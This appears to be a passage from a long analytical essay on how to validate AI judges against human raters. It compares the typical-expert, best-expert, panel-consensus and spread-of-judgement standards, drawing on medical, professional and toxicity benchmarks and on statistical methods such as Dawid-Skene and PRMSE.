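GPT-4 is long out of date, but a more capable model doesn't necessarily agree with experts more often. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) tested several AI judges on 576 pairs of answers to difficult medical cases, using only pairs on which all the reviewing clinicians had given the same verdict. Gemma-4-31B, a small open model from Google, matched the clinicians' verdict 76 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, did so 66 percent of the time, less often than any of the open models. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for every judge, which may have hurt the stronger model more. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been right sometimes when all the clinicians were wrong, though this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

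Experts deserve this authority only in some fields. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that expert judgement differs in kind from lay judgement. They suggest that a novice may judge a medical answer by its tone or length, while a clinician checks whether it gets the urgency right and separates established treatments from disputed ones. They work for or with Forum AI, a company that builds AI judges from interviews with experts, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But they also draw on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to argue that expert intuition is trustworthy only when the field has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Long-range political forecasting lacks those conditions and experts have a poor record at it, so there is little reason to hold an AI judge of political forecasts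 to the standard of the most celebrated pundit.

### How close AI judges come to experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares an automated grader with human experts on OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. The tasks include legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs. Experts from the relevant occupation and a grader built from GPT-5 each judged whether the AI's work or a professional's was better, or called a tie. The experts took over an hour per comparison. Two verdicts counted as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if only one was a tie, and no agreement if they favored opposite sides. On this measure, the automated grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7 percent, and the experts' agreement with each other averaged 70.8 percent.

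The five-point gap is small but uneven. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that AI models often favour their own output. They excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks because it couldn't grade them reliably, and they don't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

Newer comparisons have mixed results. *MKA* (2026) applies GDPval's measure to pass/fail criteria for professional tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) checks how often two graders' scores fall within ten percentage points of each other. *PRBench* (2025) has experts and AI judges mark answers to 101 professional problems against a rubric. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts and an AI judge choose between AI-written research reports. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had 47 business experts spend more than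 4,000 hours grading AI advice on executive decisions, and compared their rankings with an AI judge's.

| Source | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *PRBench* | Cohen's kappa, best judge | 0.605 | 0.589 |
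| *The Alien Space of Science* | Agreement | 68% | 58% |
| Arnal and colleagues | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Some of these gaps are misleading. The *MKA* judge's agreement rate with people was 96.4 percent of the rate between people, but disagreements were 19 times as common when the judge was involved. It disagreed with people on 3.8 percent of the criteria, while they disagreed with each other on only 0.2 percent. The judge in the business study was on average 6.4 points more lenient than the human graders, a bias that would inflate its scores. On *PRBench*, the judge was ahead on kappa but slightly behind on a second measure. The study of research reports used only ten pairs.

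The *EuroExec* result is the hardest to interpret. Kendall's tau measures how consistently two raters rank the same things. A tau of 0.47 means the judge and an expert put two answers in the same order about 74 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for two experts. Arnal and colleagues call the judge's lead an artefact, because the judge overrated the strongest models and underrated the weakest. Exaggerated gaps alone can't raise tau, which depends only on order. But a judge could get a high tau by recognising which models are generally good and paying little attention to how each handled the question. Such a judge would be useful for ranking models but poor at grading individual answers.

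### The HealthBench grader

Medicine offers the largest comparison of this kind. HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, includes 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether an AI's answer meets a criterion. A judge can't get by on raw agreement here, because 77 percent of the verdicts are "met". HealthBench therefore uses a score called macro F1. For the "met" verdicts,

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + judge only + physician only)

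where "both" counts the times that judge and physician each chose "met", and the other two terms count the times that only one of them did. The same calculation for "not met" gives a second F1, and macro F1 is the average of the two. A judge that marked everything as met would have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro F1 of 0.709, which *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes as roughly how well physicians agree with one another. Physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases, mostly over answers of middling quality. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested Gemma-4-31B on the same data, and it scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the physicians scored higher than the graders, with 0.728 against 0.667 to 0.674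 on 52 cases that overlap with the original data. The Gemma comparison used a much larger sample and deserves more weight, but whether an AI judge outscores physicians evidently depends on the cases.

Good agreement with physicians on the criteria they checked is also weak evidence that a grader is accurate on the rest. GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B match physicians almost equally well, but they score answers from the same OpenAI model differently. GPT-4.1 gives them 53.0 percent on the full benchmark and 22.8 percent on its hardest 1,000 conversations, while Gemma gives them 59.9 and 34.4 percent. Most of the difference comes from criteria that each apply to a single conversation, on which Gemma is more lenient. The physicians judged only 34 general criteria, so their verdicts don't show which grader is more accurate on the conversation-specific ones.

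All of these comparisons apply the typical standard to a select group, rather than the best standard. Some studies with very senior experts use an even lower standard. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its AI grader with three Chinese physicians who hold the rank of chief physician. The grader passes if its score is at least as high as the lower quartile of theirs, or if its 95 percent confidence interval includes their average. It can therefore pass while scoring below the median physician. The second condition is also easier to meet on a smaller test, because the confidence interval is wider.

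### Sandwiching

One line of research builds a higher standard into its experiments. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed it in 2021, and researchers now call it sandwiching. It requires a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, so that the model is sandwiched between them. The experiment then has three steps:

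1. Non-experts try to get correct answers or good work out of the model. They may use any method, including help from AI systems, but they may not consult experts.
2. Experts who took no part check the results.
3. The method succeeds if the non-experts have reached the verdicts that the experts would have given.

The aim is to prepare for AI systems that know more than anyone who oversees them. Non-experts take the place of future experts overseeing such systems, and current experts can check whether the method worked.

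Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version in 2022. Participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long passages they had too little time to read, while chatting with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. They did substantially better than the assistant alone or participants without it. The researchers used the benchmarks' answer keys in place of live experts.

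The typical standard would make this experiment too easy to pass. If the non-experts only had to do as well as other non-experts, almost any help would count as a success, including help from an assistant that shared their blind spots. Comparing the non-experts with experts exposes those blind spots, unless the experts share them. But the experiment needs experts who are better than the model, and on some tasks they are becoming hard to find.

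### Who counts as the best

"The best expert" often means a different person for each task. Suppose three engineers review code, one specialising in security, one in speed and one in readability. Each catches 90 percent of the problems in their own speciality and 60 percent in the other two, so each averages 70 percent across the three areas. Taking the best result in each area gives a score of 90 percent, which none of the three can reach alone.

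*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a composite of this kind. It tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, which is research skill rather than oversight, but it also required a definition of expert performance. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience of the relevant problems and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt on each became the expert baseline. This baseline took an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

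This baseline is hard to beat, because the human result on each task is the best of at least two, while the model's result is an average of six attempts. That makes the model's win more convincing. But the same composite could be too strict as a bar for acceptance, because a developer who used it might reject an AI system that was better than any available person.

A composite can still be a fair standard if someone can assign each task to the right expert in advance. A company that knows its engineers' specialities can send security questions to the security engineer and get the 90 percent. TasteVal chose the winners after seeing the results, so its baseline reflects luck as well as skill.

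### The luck of the top scorer

Choosing the best performer after the fact inflates the standard even if everyone is equally good. If the scores of *n* equally skilled people vary by chance in the usual bell-shaped way, the top score will on average be this many standard deviations above the mean:

E[top score] = ∫ n · x · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The integral over all x is 0.56 for two people, 0.85 for three, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

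If five reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time in the long run, luck alone will give their scores on a 100-item test a standard deviation of 4 points. The top scorer can expect about 84.7 percent (80 + 1.163 × 4) without being any better than the others. An AI judge that is right 82 percent of the time is better than all five, but it will usually score below the top reviewer and appear to fail the best-human standard. A developer who recruited ten such reviewers instead of five would raise that standard to about 86 percent without finding anyone more skilled.

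Supporters of the best standard have a good answer to this. They can pick the expert using one set of items and measure that person on another, so that the winner's luck doesn't carry over. In the example, the top scorer's expected score on the second set is 80 percent, and the judge will more often outscore that person, as it should.

If the reviewers do differ in skill, the top scorer should still lead on the second set, but only by the amount due to skill. Suppose the reviewers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points, the same as the effect of luck. The top scorer of five will then be about 6.6 points above average on the first set. Half of that lead is luck, so the same person can expect to be about 3.3 points above average on the second. That smaller lead is a fair estimate of what the developer would gain by using this expert. A longer test would also reduce the effect of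 luck and identify the best person more reliably.

Having five experts each judge 100 extra items would take over 500 hours at GDPval's rate of more than an hour per comparison. Developers can save that time by selecting experts on reputation or seniority, as King and Worthington did for peer review. Reputation doesn't depend on luck in the test, but it may reflect things other than accuracy.

Using separate items also doesn't settle how to score the experts. *JHealthBench-L* reports that the two physicians who labelled the Japanese benchmark had a macro F1 of 0.756 with each other. Against the final labels, which resolved their disagreements, one scored 0.858 and the other 0.898. The second physician may be more accurate, or the disagreements may simply have been resolved in that physician's favour more often. The developer needs ground truth to tell which, and can then use it to score the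 judge directly. The best expert's score then becomes a guide to how much accuracy is achievable.

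## The case for a panel's agreed verdict

A developer can get the accuracy of the best expert without knowing who that is. Suppose the five graders from the earlier example, who are right 62, 70, 74, 78 and 90 percent of the time, mark each answer pass or fail and make mistakes independently of one another. A majority vote among them is then right 90.0 percent of the time, the same as the best grader. The vote is wrong only when at least three of the five make a mistake on the same answer, which is less likely than a mistake by any one of the four weaker graders.

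Giving more weight to the better graders improves the vote. If *p* is a grader's accuracy, and passes and fails are equally common and equally hard to grade, the ideal weight is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). That is 2.20 for the best grader and 0.49 for the worst, whose vote then never changes the result. The weighted vote is right 92.5 percent of the time, more often than any of the five graders alone, but the developer has to know or estimate each grader's accuracy to set the weights.

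These results depend heavily on the graders' errors being independent. Suppose all five graders are wrong together on a tenth of the answers, perhaps because they all fall for the same kind of confident error, and each grader's overall accuracy stays the same. The vote is then wrong on that tenth and right on 97.1 percent of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 87.4 percent.

| Whose verdict | Independent mistakes | All wrong together on a tenth |
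|---|---|---|
| Average grader | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Best grader | 90% | 90% |
| Majority vote | 90.0% | 87.4% |
| Weighted vote | 92.5% | 89.5% |

With the shared blind spot, the best grader is better than either vote. Adding graders with the same blind spot can move the vote closer to 90 percent but never above it.

People can make the same mistakes without influencing each other, because some items are hard for everyone. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) therefore includes the difficulty of each item in its model of how people label data. Full independence is probably rare, so the 90.0 percent is best read as what a panel can achieve in favourable conditions.

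Even an imperfect majority vote saves the developer from having to identify the best judge. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, the three AI judges had kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 with the human consensus, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74, only 0.01 below the best judge's.

### How many non-experts equal one expert

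Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, measured how many untrained workers it takes to match an expert. Six experts had rated news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Snow and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for ten ratings of each of 100 headlines. They compared the workers' average ratings with the average of five experts, and each expert with the other five. The table gives the correlations.

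| Quality rated | One expert | Ten workers averaged | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Positive or negative | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | More than 10 |

Over all seven qualities, four workers equalled one expert on average. The 7,000 ratings cost two dollars in total.

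In another task, ten workers chose which meaning "president" had in each of 177 passages. Their vote differed from the experts' answer key only once, by nine to one, and the key was wrong because it had classified the Egyptian president as the head of a company. The workers did less well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A vote of ten matched the key on 89.7 percent of items, while earlier studies had found that experts agreed with each other on 91 to 96 percent.

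Averaging could strengthen the crowd's agreement with the experts in the headline study because a single worker's ratings already had an average correlation of 0.43 with theirs. In SummEval, even the crowd's average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. A developer can check whether a crowd's ratings correlate with experts' by having experts label a small sample before paying for a large crowd.

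### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A weighted vote requires error rates, and a developer without correct answers can't measure them directly. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for errors in patient records. Their method estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates in turn:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
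2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater gives each label to items of each true kind. This produces a table of error rates for every rater, and an estimate of how common each label is.
3. Treat those error rates as correct, and recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π_k is the share of items whose true label is *k*, and θ_j(k, y) is the probability that rater *j* gives the label *y* to such an item, then

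P(true label is k, given the ratings) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k, y_1) × θ_2(k, y_2) × …

The method keeps separate error rates for each kind of item, so it can overrule a majority. Suppose a fifth of code changes contain a security hole. Each of five reviewers spots 40 percent of the holes and wrongly reports a hole in 1 percent of sound changes. Four of them approve a change and one reports a hole. For a change with a hole, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.0104. For a sound change, it gives 0.8 × 0.99⁴ × 0.01, or 0.0077. The chance that the hole is real is 57 percent, although a majority vote would approve the change. The single report outweighs the four approvals because these reviewers miss holes much more often than they report false ones.

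In one simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), three raters drawn from a pool of five experts and seven mediocre raters labeled each item. A majority vote recovered the true label 85.4 percent of the time, and the Dawid–Skene method 88.7 percent. In another simulation, where raters made more mistakes on one kind of item than on the other, the figures were 79.4 and 88.1 percent. Snow and colleagues used a simpler version of this method on real data. They estimated each worker's error rates from items with expert labels and weighted the votes accordingly, which raised accuracy on the sentence task by an average of 4.0 points.

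The method works less well on small samples. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine AI judges, points out that when there are few items, inaccurate estimates of the judges' error rates add to the method's own error. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the original fitting procedure often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so a rater estimated never to make a certain mistake can overrule everyone else. They avoid this by starting from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60 percent of the time.

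Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because the method assumes that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which have similar training data and prompts. A calculation that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it uses each judge's exact error rates. The method also has no answer key, so it can't distinguish a shared mistake from correct agreement. If four of five reviewers all miss the same kind of hole, it is likely to overestimate how often the fifth raises false alarms.

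### Discussion until agreement

Discussion can fix some of these mistakes, because one member can show the others what they missed. The best-known test in medical AI concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that doctors grade on a five-step scale from photographs of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately. They then discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted the same grade, which is called adjudication.

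The panel's final grades included 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74.4 and 82.1 percent of these, and a majority vote of their original grades caught 88.1 percent. The panel identified the remaining 25 cases only through discussion. In 22 of them, the majority had originally seen no disease.

The specialists' scores are too generous because Krause and colleagues compared them with a standard that the same three specialists had set. The five graders show how large this effect can be. If their mistakes are independent, the one who is right 74 percent of the time agrees with the panel's vote on 77.5 percent of answers. An equally accurate outsider agrees with the panel on only 69.2 percent, because the outsider has no vote.

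Three ophthalmologists who took no part in the discussions provide a fairer test. Separately they caught between 74.9 and 76.4 percent of the cases, and their majority vote caught 83.8 percent. The vote caught more cases than the best specialist did alone, but it also raised false alarms on 1.9 percent of the other photographs, compared with the specialist's 0.7 percent. The panel therefore roughly matched a specialist who was better than any of its members, as expected from majority voting when the voters' mistakes don't overlap too much.

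The choice of panel verdict also affected how good an AI system appeared to be. Krause and colleagues trained a model to grade the photographs and tried giving it sharper images. They measured its ability to detect mild or worse disease by the chance that it would score a diseased eye above a healthy one. Sharper images improved this figure by only about 1 percent when the model was judged against the specialists' majority vote, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when the model was judged against the grades reached by discussion. Using the majority vote had hidden most of a real improvement, probably because the specialists had missed some of the tiny lesions that the model could now detect.

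### When the most persuasive member wins

Critics of discussion worry that the most confident or senior member will get their way. If one grader always prevailed, and each of the five was equally likely to be that grader, the panel would be right 74.8 percent of the time, which is the accuracy of a typical grader, though the developer would have paid for five. Discussion does better than a vote only if people are more persuasive when they are right.

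The retinopathy results are compatible with both views. Discussion changed the grades of 113 photographs, making 97 more severe and 16 less severe. In the 22 cases where the majority had seen no disease and the panel settled on moderate disease, at least two of the three specialists had changed their minds. A lone member who points to a real lesion would produce this pattern, but so would a forceful member who errs on the side of caution. The model's improvement with sharper images is some evidence for the first explanation, since persuasion can't affect how a model grades an image. It is not conclusive, because Krause and colleagues had also used grades reached by discussion to choose the model's settings.

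Confidence probably does less harm when panel members can point to something, such as a lesion or a line of code, than when they are debating taste. Even on factual questions, a panel may be agreeing partly on a definition. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied AI agents that handle airline and retail customers' requests. Im and a colleague separately labelled 120 conversations. They agreed only 65 percent of the time on whether the agent had followed company policy, with a kappa of 0.317.

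They then met and agreed to count an agent as compliant if its final result complied, even if it had corrected missteps along the way. When they relabelled the conversations separately, their agreement rose to 74.2 percent but their kappa fell to 0.306. Both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49 to 63 percent. So the meeting had moved their answers in the same direction without clearly improving their ability to tell which conversations broke the policy. They still disagreed on at least one of the three questions in 62 of the 120 conversations, and they resolved these disagreements in another meeting.

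The agreed labels were still useful for finding the AI judges' errors. In 11 conversations, both annotators accepted that the agent had made a change it should not have, such as cancelling a booking against policy. The main AI judge passed all 11, although it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it judged a conversation twice. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, passed six. When given the policy document, Sol passed none of the 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct.

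The policy labels are less trustworthy. None of the four automatic methods that Im tested on all the conversations matched them better than always answering "compliant" would. The judges may be poor at detecting violations, but a judge working only from the policy can also be marked wrong for not following a rule the panel adopted later. Developers who grade a judge against a panel's verdict should give it the panel's rules.

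In both Im's study and the study by Krause and colleagues, panel members recorded their verdicts before talking. That doesn't stop a forceful member from swaying the others, but it lets a developer see how often discussion overturned the majority and whose view prevailed. Giving the same items to a second panel would be a stronger check. Krause and colleagues recommend comparing different panels in future work.

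### Scoring against an estimated true score

Educational testing has a way to compare a machine with a panel when most essays have only one or two marks. It defines an essay's true score as the average mark it would get from an unlimited number of markers of the same kind. The measure, called proportional reduction in mean squared error or PRMSE, is

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared distance between machine scores and true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

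A machine that always gives the true score gets 1, and one that gives every essay the average gets 0.

Nobody observes the true scores, but two independent marks on the same essays are enough to estimate this figure. Half the average squared difference between the two marks gives the error variance of a single marker. RSMTool, a software package for evaluating automated scoring, measures how far the machine's scores are from the average human mark and subtracts the part due to human error.

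Suppose the true scores have a variance of 1, each marker has an error variance of 0.5, and the machine's average squared distance from the mean of two marks is 0.45. Averaging two marks halves the error variance, so human error contributes 0.25 to that figure. The remaining 0.20 is the machine's average squared distance from the true scores, which gives it a PRMSE of 0.80. A single human marker would have a PRMSE of 0.50, and the average of five markers would have 0.90. The machine is therefore better than a typical marker and worse than a panel of five, which ordinary agreement statistics can't show.

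They also change with the quality of the markers. If a developer applied the same formula to one person's marks instead of the true scores, this machine would get 0.53. If the markers were more careless, with an error variance of 1, the same machine would get 0.40. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, found that the quality of human ratings affected traditional measures so much that evaluations using ratings of different quality couldn't be compared.

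Researchers still use the measure in different ways. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) suggests accepting an AI grader if its PRMSE is high enough and comparable to that of a second human marker, which is still the typical human standard but with a better measure. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* notes that the field had no established pass mark. The number of markers also matters in training. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) finds that scores for French essays were more reliable when many people contributed to each one, and questions the reported performance of systems trained on a single marker's scores.

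A true score in this sense can still be wrong, because the calculation removes only the mistakes that markers don't share. The correction that Narayanan applied to the SummEval ratings has the same limit.

### An AI judge against four people

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) describes a judge that seems to pass the panel standard comfortably. It rated how well AI-generated images matched a description, from 0 to 2. Four people rated 168 of the same images, and the judge's agreement with their majority verdict (kappa = 0.729) was higher than the agreement between any two of them.

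Much of that lead comes from scoring only the judge against the combined verdict, the problem that He and colleagues corrected. The judge's kappas with the four individual annotators ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, only slightly above the average of 0.531 between pairs of annotators. In a fairer comparison that Xu and colleagues also report, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four people, while each person's correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three. Averaging four people instead of three still helps the judge, but probably by only about 0.02. On these images, the judge does seem to have been closer to the consensus than a typical annotator was.

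The judge still had a bias that affected the study's conclusions. The study tested whether an image generator does better with its own written reasoning or with a short, accurate description of what to draw. On 40 new prompts, the judge scored images made from the short description 0.38 points higher. Two human annotators put the difference at 0.03, and Xu and colleagues dropped the claim that the description was better. Their earlier check for this kind of bias could not have detected one smaller than about 0.45 points. Passing the panel standard on average is therefore weak evidence that a judge is unbiased in the particular comparison a developer wants to make.

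Comparing an AI judge with a panel, but experts with each other, can also hide a weaker judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares AI judges with the combined labels of five experts. On whether a proposed law was valid, the judge's kappa with the combined label was 0.82, while the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. The paper treats this as comparable to human agreement. But a combined label is easier to match than a single expert's, and the judge still only reached the bottom of the human range, so it probably agrees with individual experts less than they agree with each other.

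### What a panel costs

A panel of five costs five times as much per item as one grader, and discussion takes extra time. Suppose a developer can afford 600 human verdicts to test the AI judge that is right 79 percent of the time. One typical grader could label 600 answers, or all five graders could label 120. If the judge's and graders' mistakes are all independent, the judge will agree with the single grader about 64 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 4 points, and with the panel's vote about 73 percent of the time, with a margin of 8 points. The panel's figure is less precise but closer to the judge's actual accuracy.

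Which test is better depends on the decision. For choosing between two judges, the 600 single labels would do at least as well, because random mistakes by the grader shrink the gap between the judges without reversing it. To decide whether a judge is good enough to use, the developer needs to know how far its verdicts are from the right answers, and the panel's labels are closer to those answers than single labels are. A cheaper option is to collect one label on most items and two on the rest, then correct for the graders' errors, as researchers who study essay grading do.

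Developers can also reserve the panel for the items where it matters most. Krause and colleagues trained their model on about 1.66 million photographs with ordinary grades. To choose the model's settings, they used another 3,737 photographs with grades reached by discussion, only 0.22 percent of the total. A few thousand panel verdicts are a small expense for an AI overseer that will make millions of decisions.

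Spending more on a panel won't produce an agreed verdict on items where people disagree. Across the three software-engineering benchmarks that He and colleagues examined, between 29 and 60 percent of items had only partial consensus among the human raters, and between 3 and 50 percent had low consensus. A vote still produces a label when raters split three to two, but an AI judge that sides with the two may be no worse than one that sides with the three.

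## The case for matching the spread of human judgement

Suppose ten people read a joke about a religious minority. Six call it harmless and four call it offensive, so a majority vote labels it harmless. If the four belong to that minority, they haven't made a mistake that the other six could correct. The label leaves out the fact that the joke offends some people and not others.

Well-informed people can have good reasons to reach different verdicts on offensiveness, taste, acceptable risk or political balance. The typical, best and panel standards all assume that there is one right verdict. Those who reject this assumption want the overseer to reproduce the range of views, or to state whose view it applies. Plank (2022) argues in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that researchers usually treat variation in labels as noise to minimise, although it can also come from subjectivity or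 from items with several plausible answers. On this view, if people split six to four over a joke, the split is information about the joke, and a developer who keeps only the majority label discards it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, argue that a reliable AI judge must learn the full distribution of preferences in a target population. Developers can train for this by penalising the distance between the judge's forecast and people's actual ratings, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in one of its two directions is

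D = Σ p_k × log(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the share of people who gave rating k, and q_k is the share that the judge predicted. An exact forecast scores 0. For the joke, a judge that predicts 90 percent "harmless" scores 0.31. A judge that predicts 45 percent scores 0.05 because its forecast is much closer to the group's actual ratings, even though it is wrong about the majority.

### Choosing the jury

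Knowing the split doesn't settle whether to remove the joke. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the person running the system settles it by choosing a jury for an AI model to imitate. The system filters toxic comments in four steps:

1. A model learns from comments that many people have rated, until it can predict how each of those people would score a new comment.
2. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation.
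3. For each new comment, the system draws raters who fit the seats, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and takes the median of the averages. The comment counts as toxic if the median reaches the level for "slightly toxic".

The system models individuals instead of groups, so two women on a jury can disagree.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of the results. The share of non-white people on the juries was 2.9 times that among the original raters. The juries' verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4 percent of the time on those comments and 37.2 percent of the time on the rest, so verdicts changed more often where opinion was more divided. Some of the changes probably come from the model rather than the choice of jurors,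 because the jury model also predicted the original raters' average scores better than the classifier did.

A moderator can choose jurors who will give the verdict the moderator wants. Gordon and colleagues concede that racist jurors would produce a racist model, and they want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. But the annotators behind a classifier trained on majority votes are also a jury, one that nobody deliberately chose, and in Gordon and colleagues' dataset they were 74 percent white.

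### When a rater could give two answers

People who hold the same view can still give different ratings. Two raters may both think a reply could reasonably count as offensive or inoffensive, yet choose different answers because the form allows only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which more than one rating is reasonable, and shows that it can make the wrong AI judge look best.

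Suppose a company wants to hide any reply that at least half of people could reasonably call offensive. It tests two judges on 100 replies, 20 of them borderline. On each borderline reply, three raters in ten accept only "offensive", three accept only "inoffensive", and four accept both but pick "inoffensive" when they have to choose. The label is therefore "inoffensive" by seven votes to three, although seven of the ten would accept "offensive", so the company should hide the reply under its own rule.

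The lenient judge makes 4 mistakes on the 80 clear replies and calls all the borderline ones inoffensive. The strict judge makes 7 mistakes on the clear replies and calls all the borderline ones offensive.

| Judge | Agreement with the forced-choice labels | Correct decisions under the company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 96% | 76% |
| Strict | 73% | 93% |

The company would pick the lenient judge and leave up 20 replies that it meant to hide.

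Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. They tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, the judge that looked best on the forced-choice ratings performed 31 percent worse than the one they would have selected using the fuller ratings.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices alone can't reveal the fuller ratings. In the example, the vote would also be seven to three if all seven firmly rejected "offensive". Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question solves this, provided raters use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item on such a form was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings on the original form.

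The company's cutoff is a policy decision, and a company that hid only what most people insist is offensive would be right to prefer the lenient judge. The best judge also depends on how many people would have accepted a second answer. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume that number when they tested judges on real online comments, because the data contained only forced choices. If none of the people who chose a non-toxic label would also have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the decisions implied by the human ratings on 61 percent of comments, and Mistral Small on 6 percent. If 40 percent of them would have accepted it, Claude matched on 42 percent and Mistral on 100 percent. A judge that called almost everything toxic would produce Mistral's scores, so accepting more answers as reasonable can favour a judge that barely distinguishes toxic comments from others.

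### Why physicians disagree

Matching the spread makes less sense if the spread comes from carelessness or missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for its source in the verdicts of HealthBench's 186 physicians. The physician's general leniency explained 2.4 percent of the variation, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent was specific to the case, meaning the combination of question, answer and criterion, and nothing they tried reduced it much.

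That 81.8 percent includes both disagreement and differences between good and bad answers that physicians agree about. Two physicians give different yes-or-no verdicts about 22 percent of the time, and the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11 out of a total of 0.181. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 61 percent of the variation, and very little of that comes from some physicians being stricter overall. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would pass only about 7 percentage points fewer answers, so choosing strict or lenient physicians for a jury would matter less than one might expect from the amount of disagreement.

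Missing information mattered more. Other labels in the dataset, which physicians had validated separately, recorded whether each question involved uncertainty and of what kind. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 percent where there was no uncertainty. Where medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty. This is a problem for the argument from legitimate difference, because one would expect good doctors to differ on questions that medicine hasn't settled. They may have agreed, though, that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

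Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest could be chance, or it could come from physicians holding stable, differing views about particular kinds of case. The data aren't enough to tell which, because 94 percent of cases had only two graders and no physician graded the same case twice.

### Two readers and five AI judges

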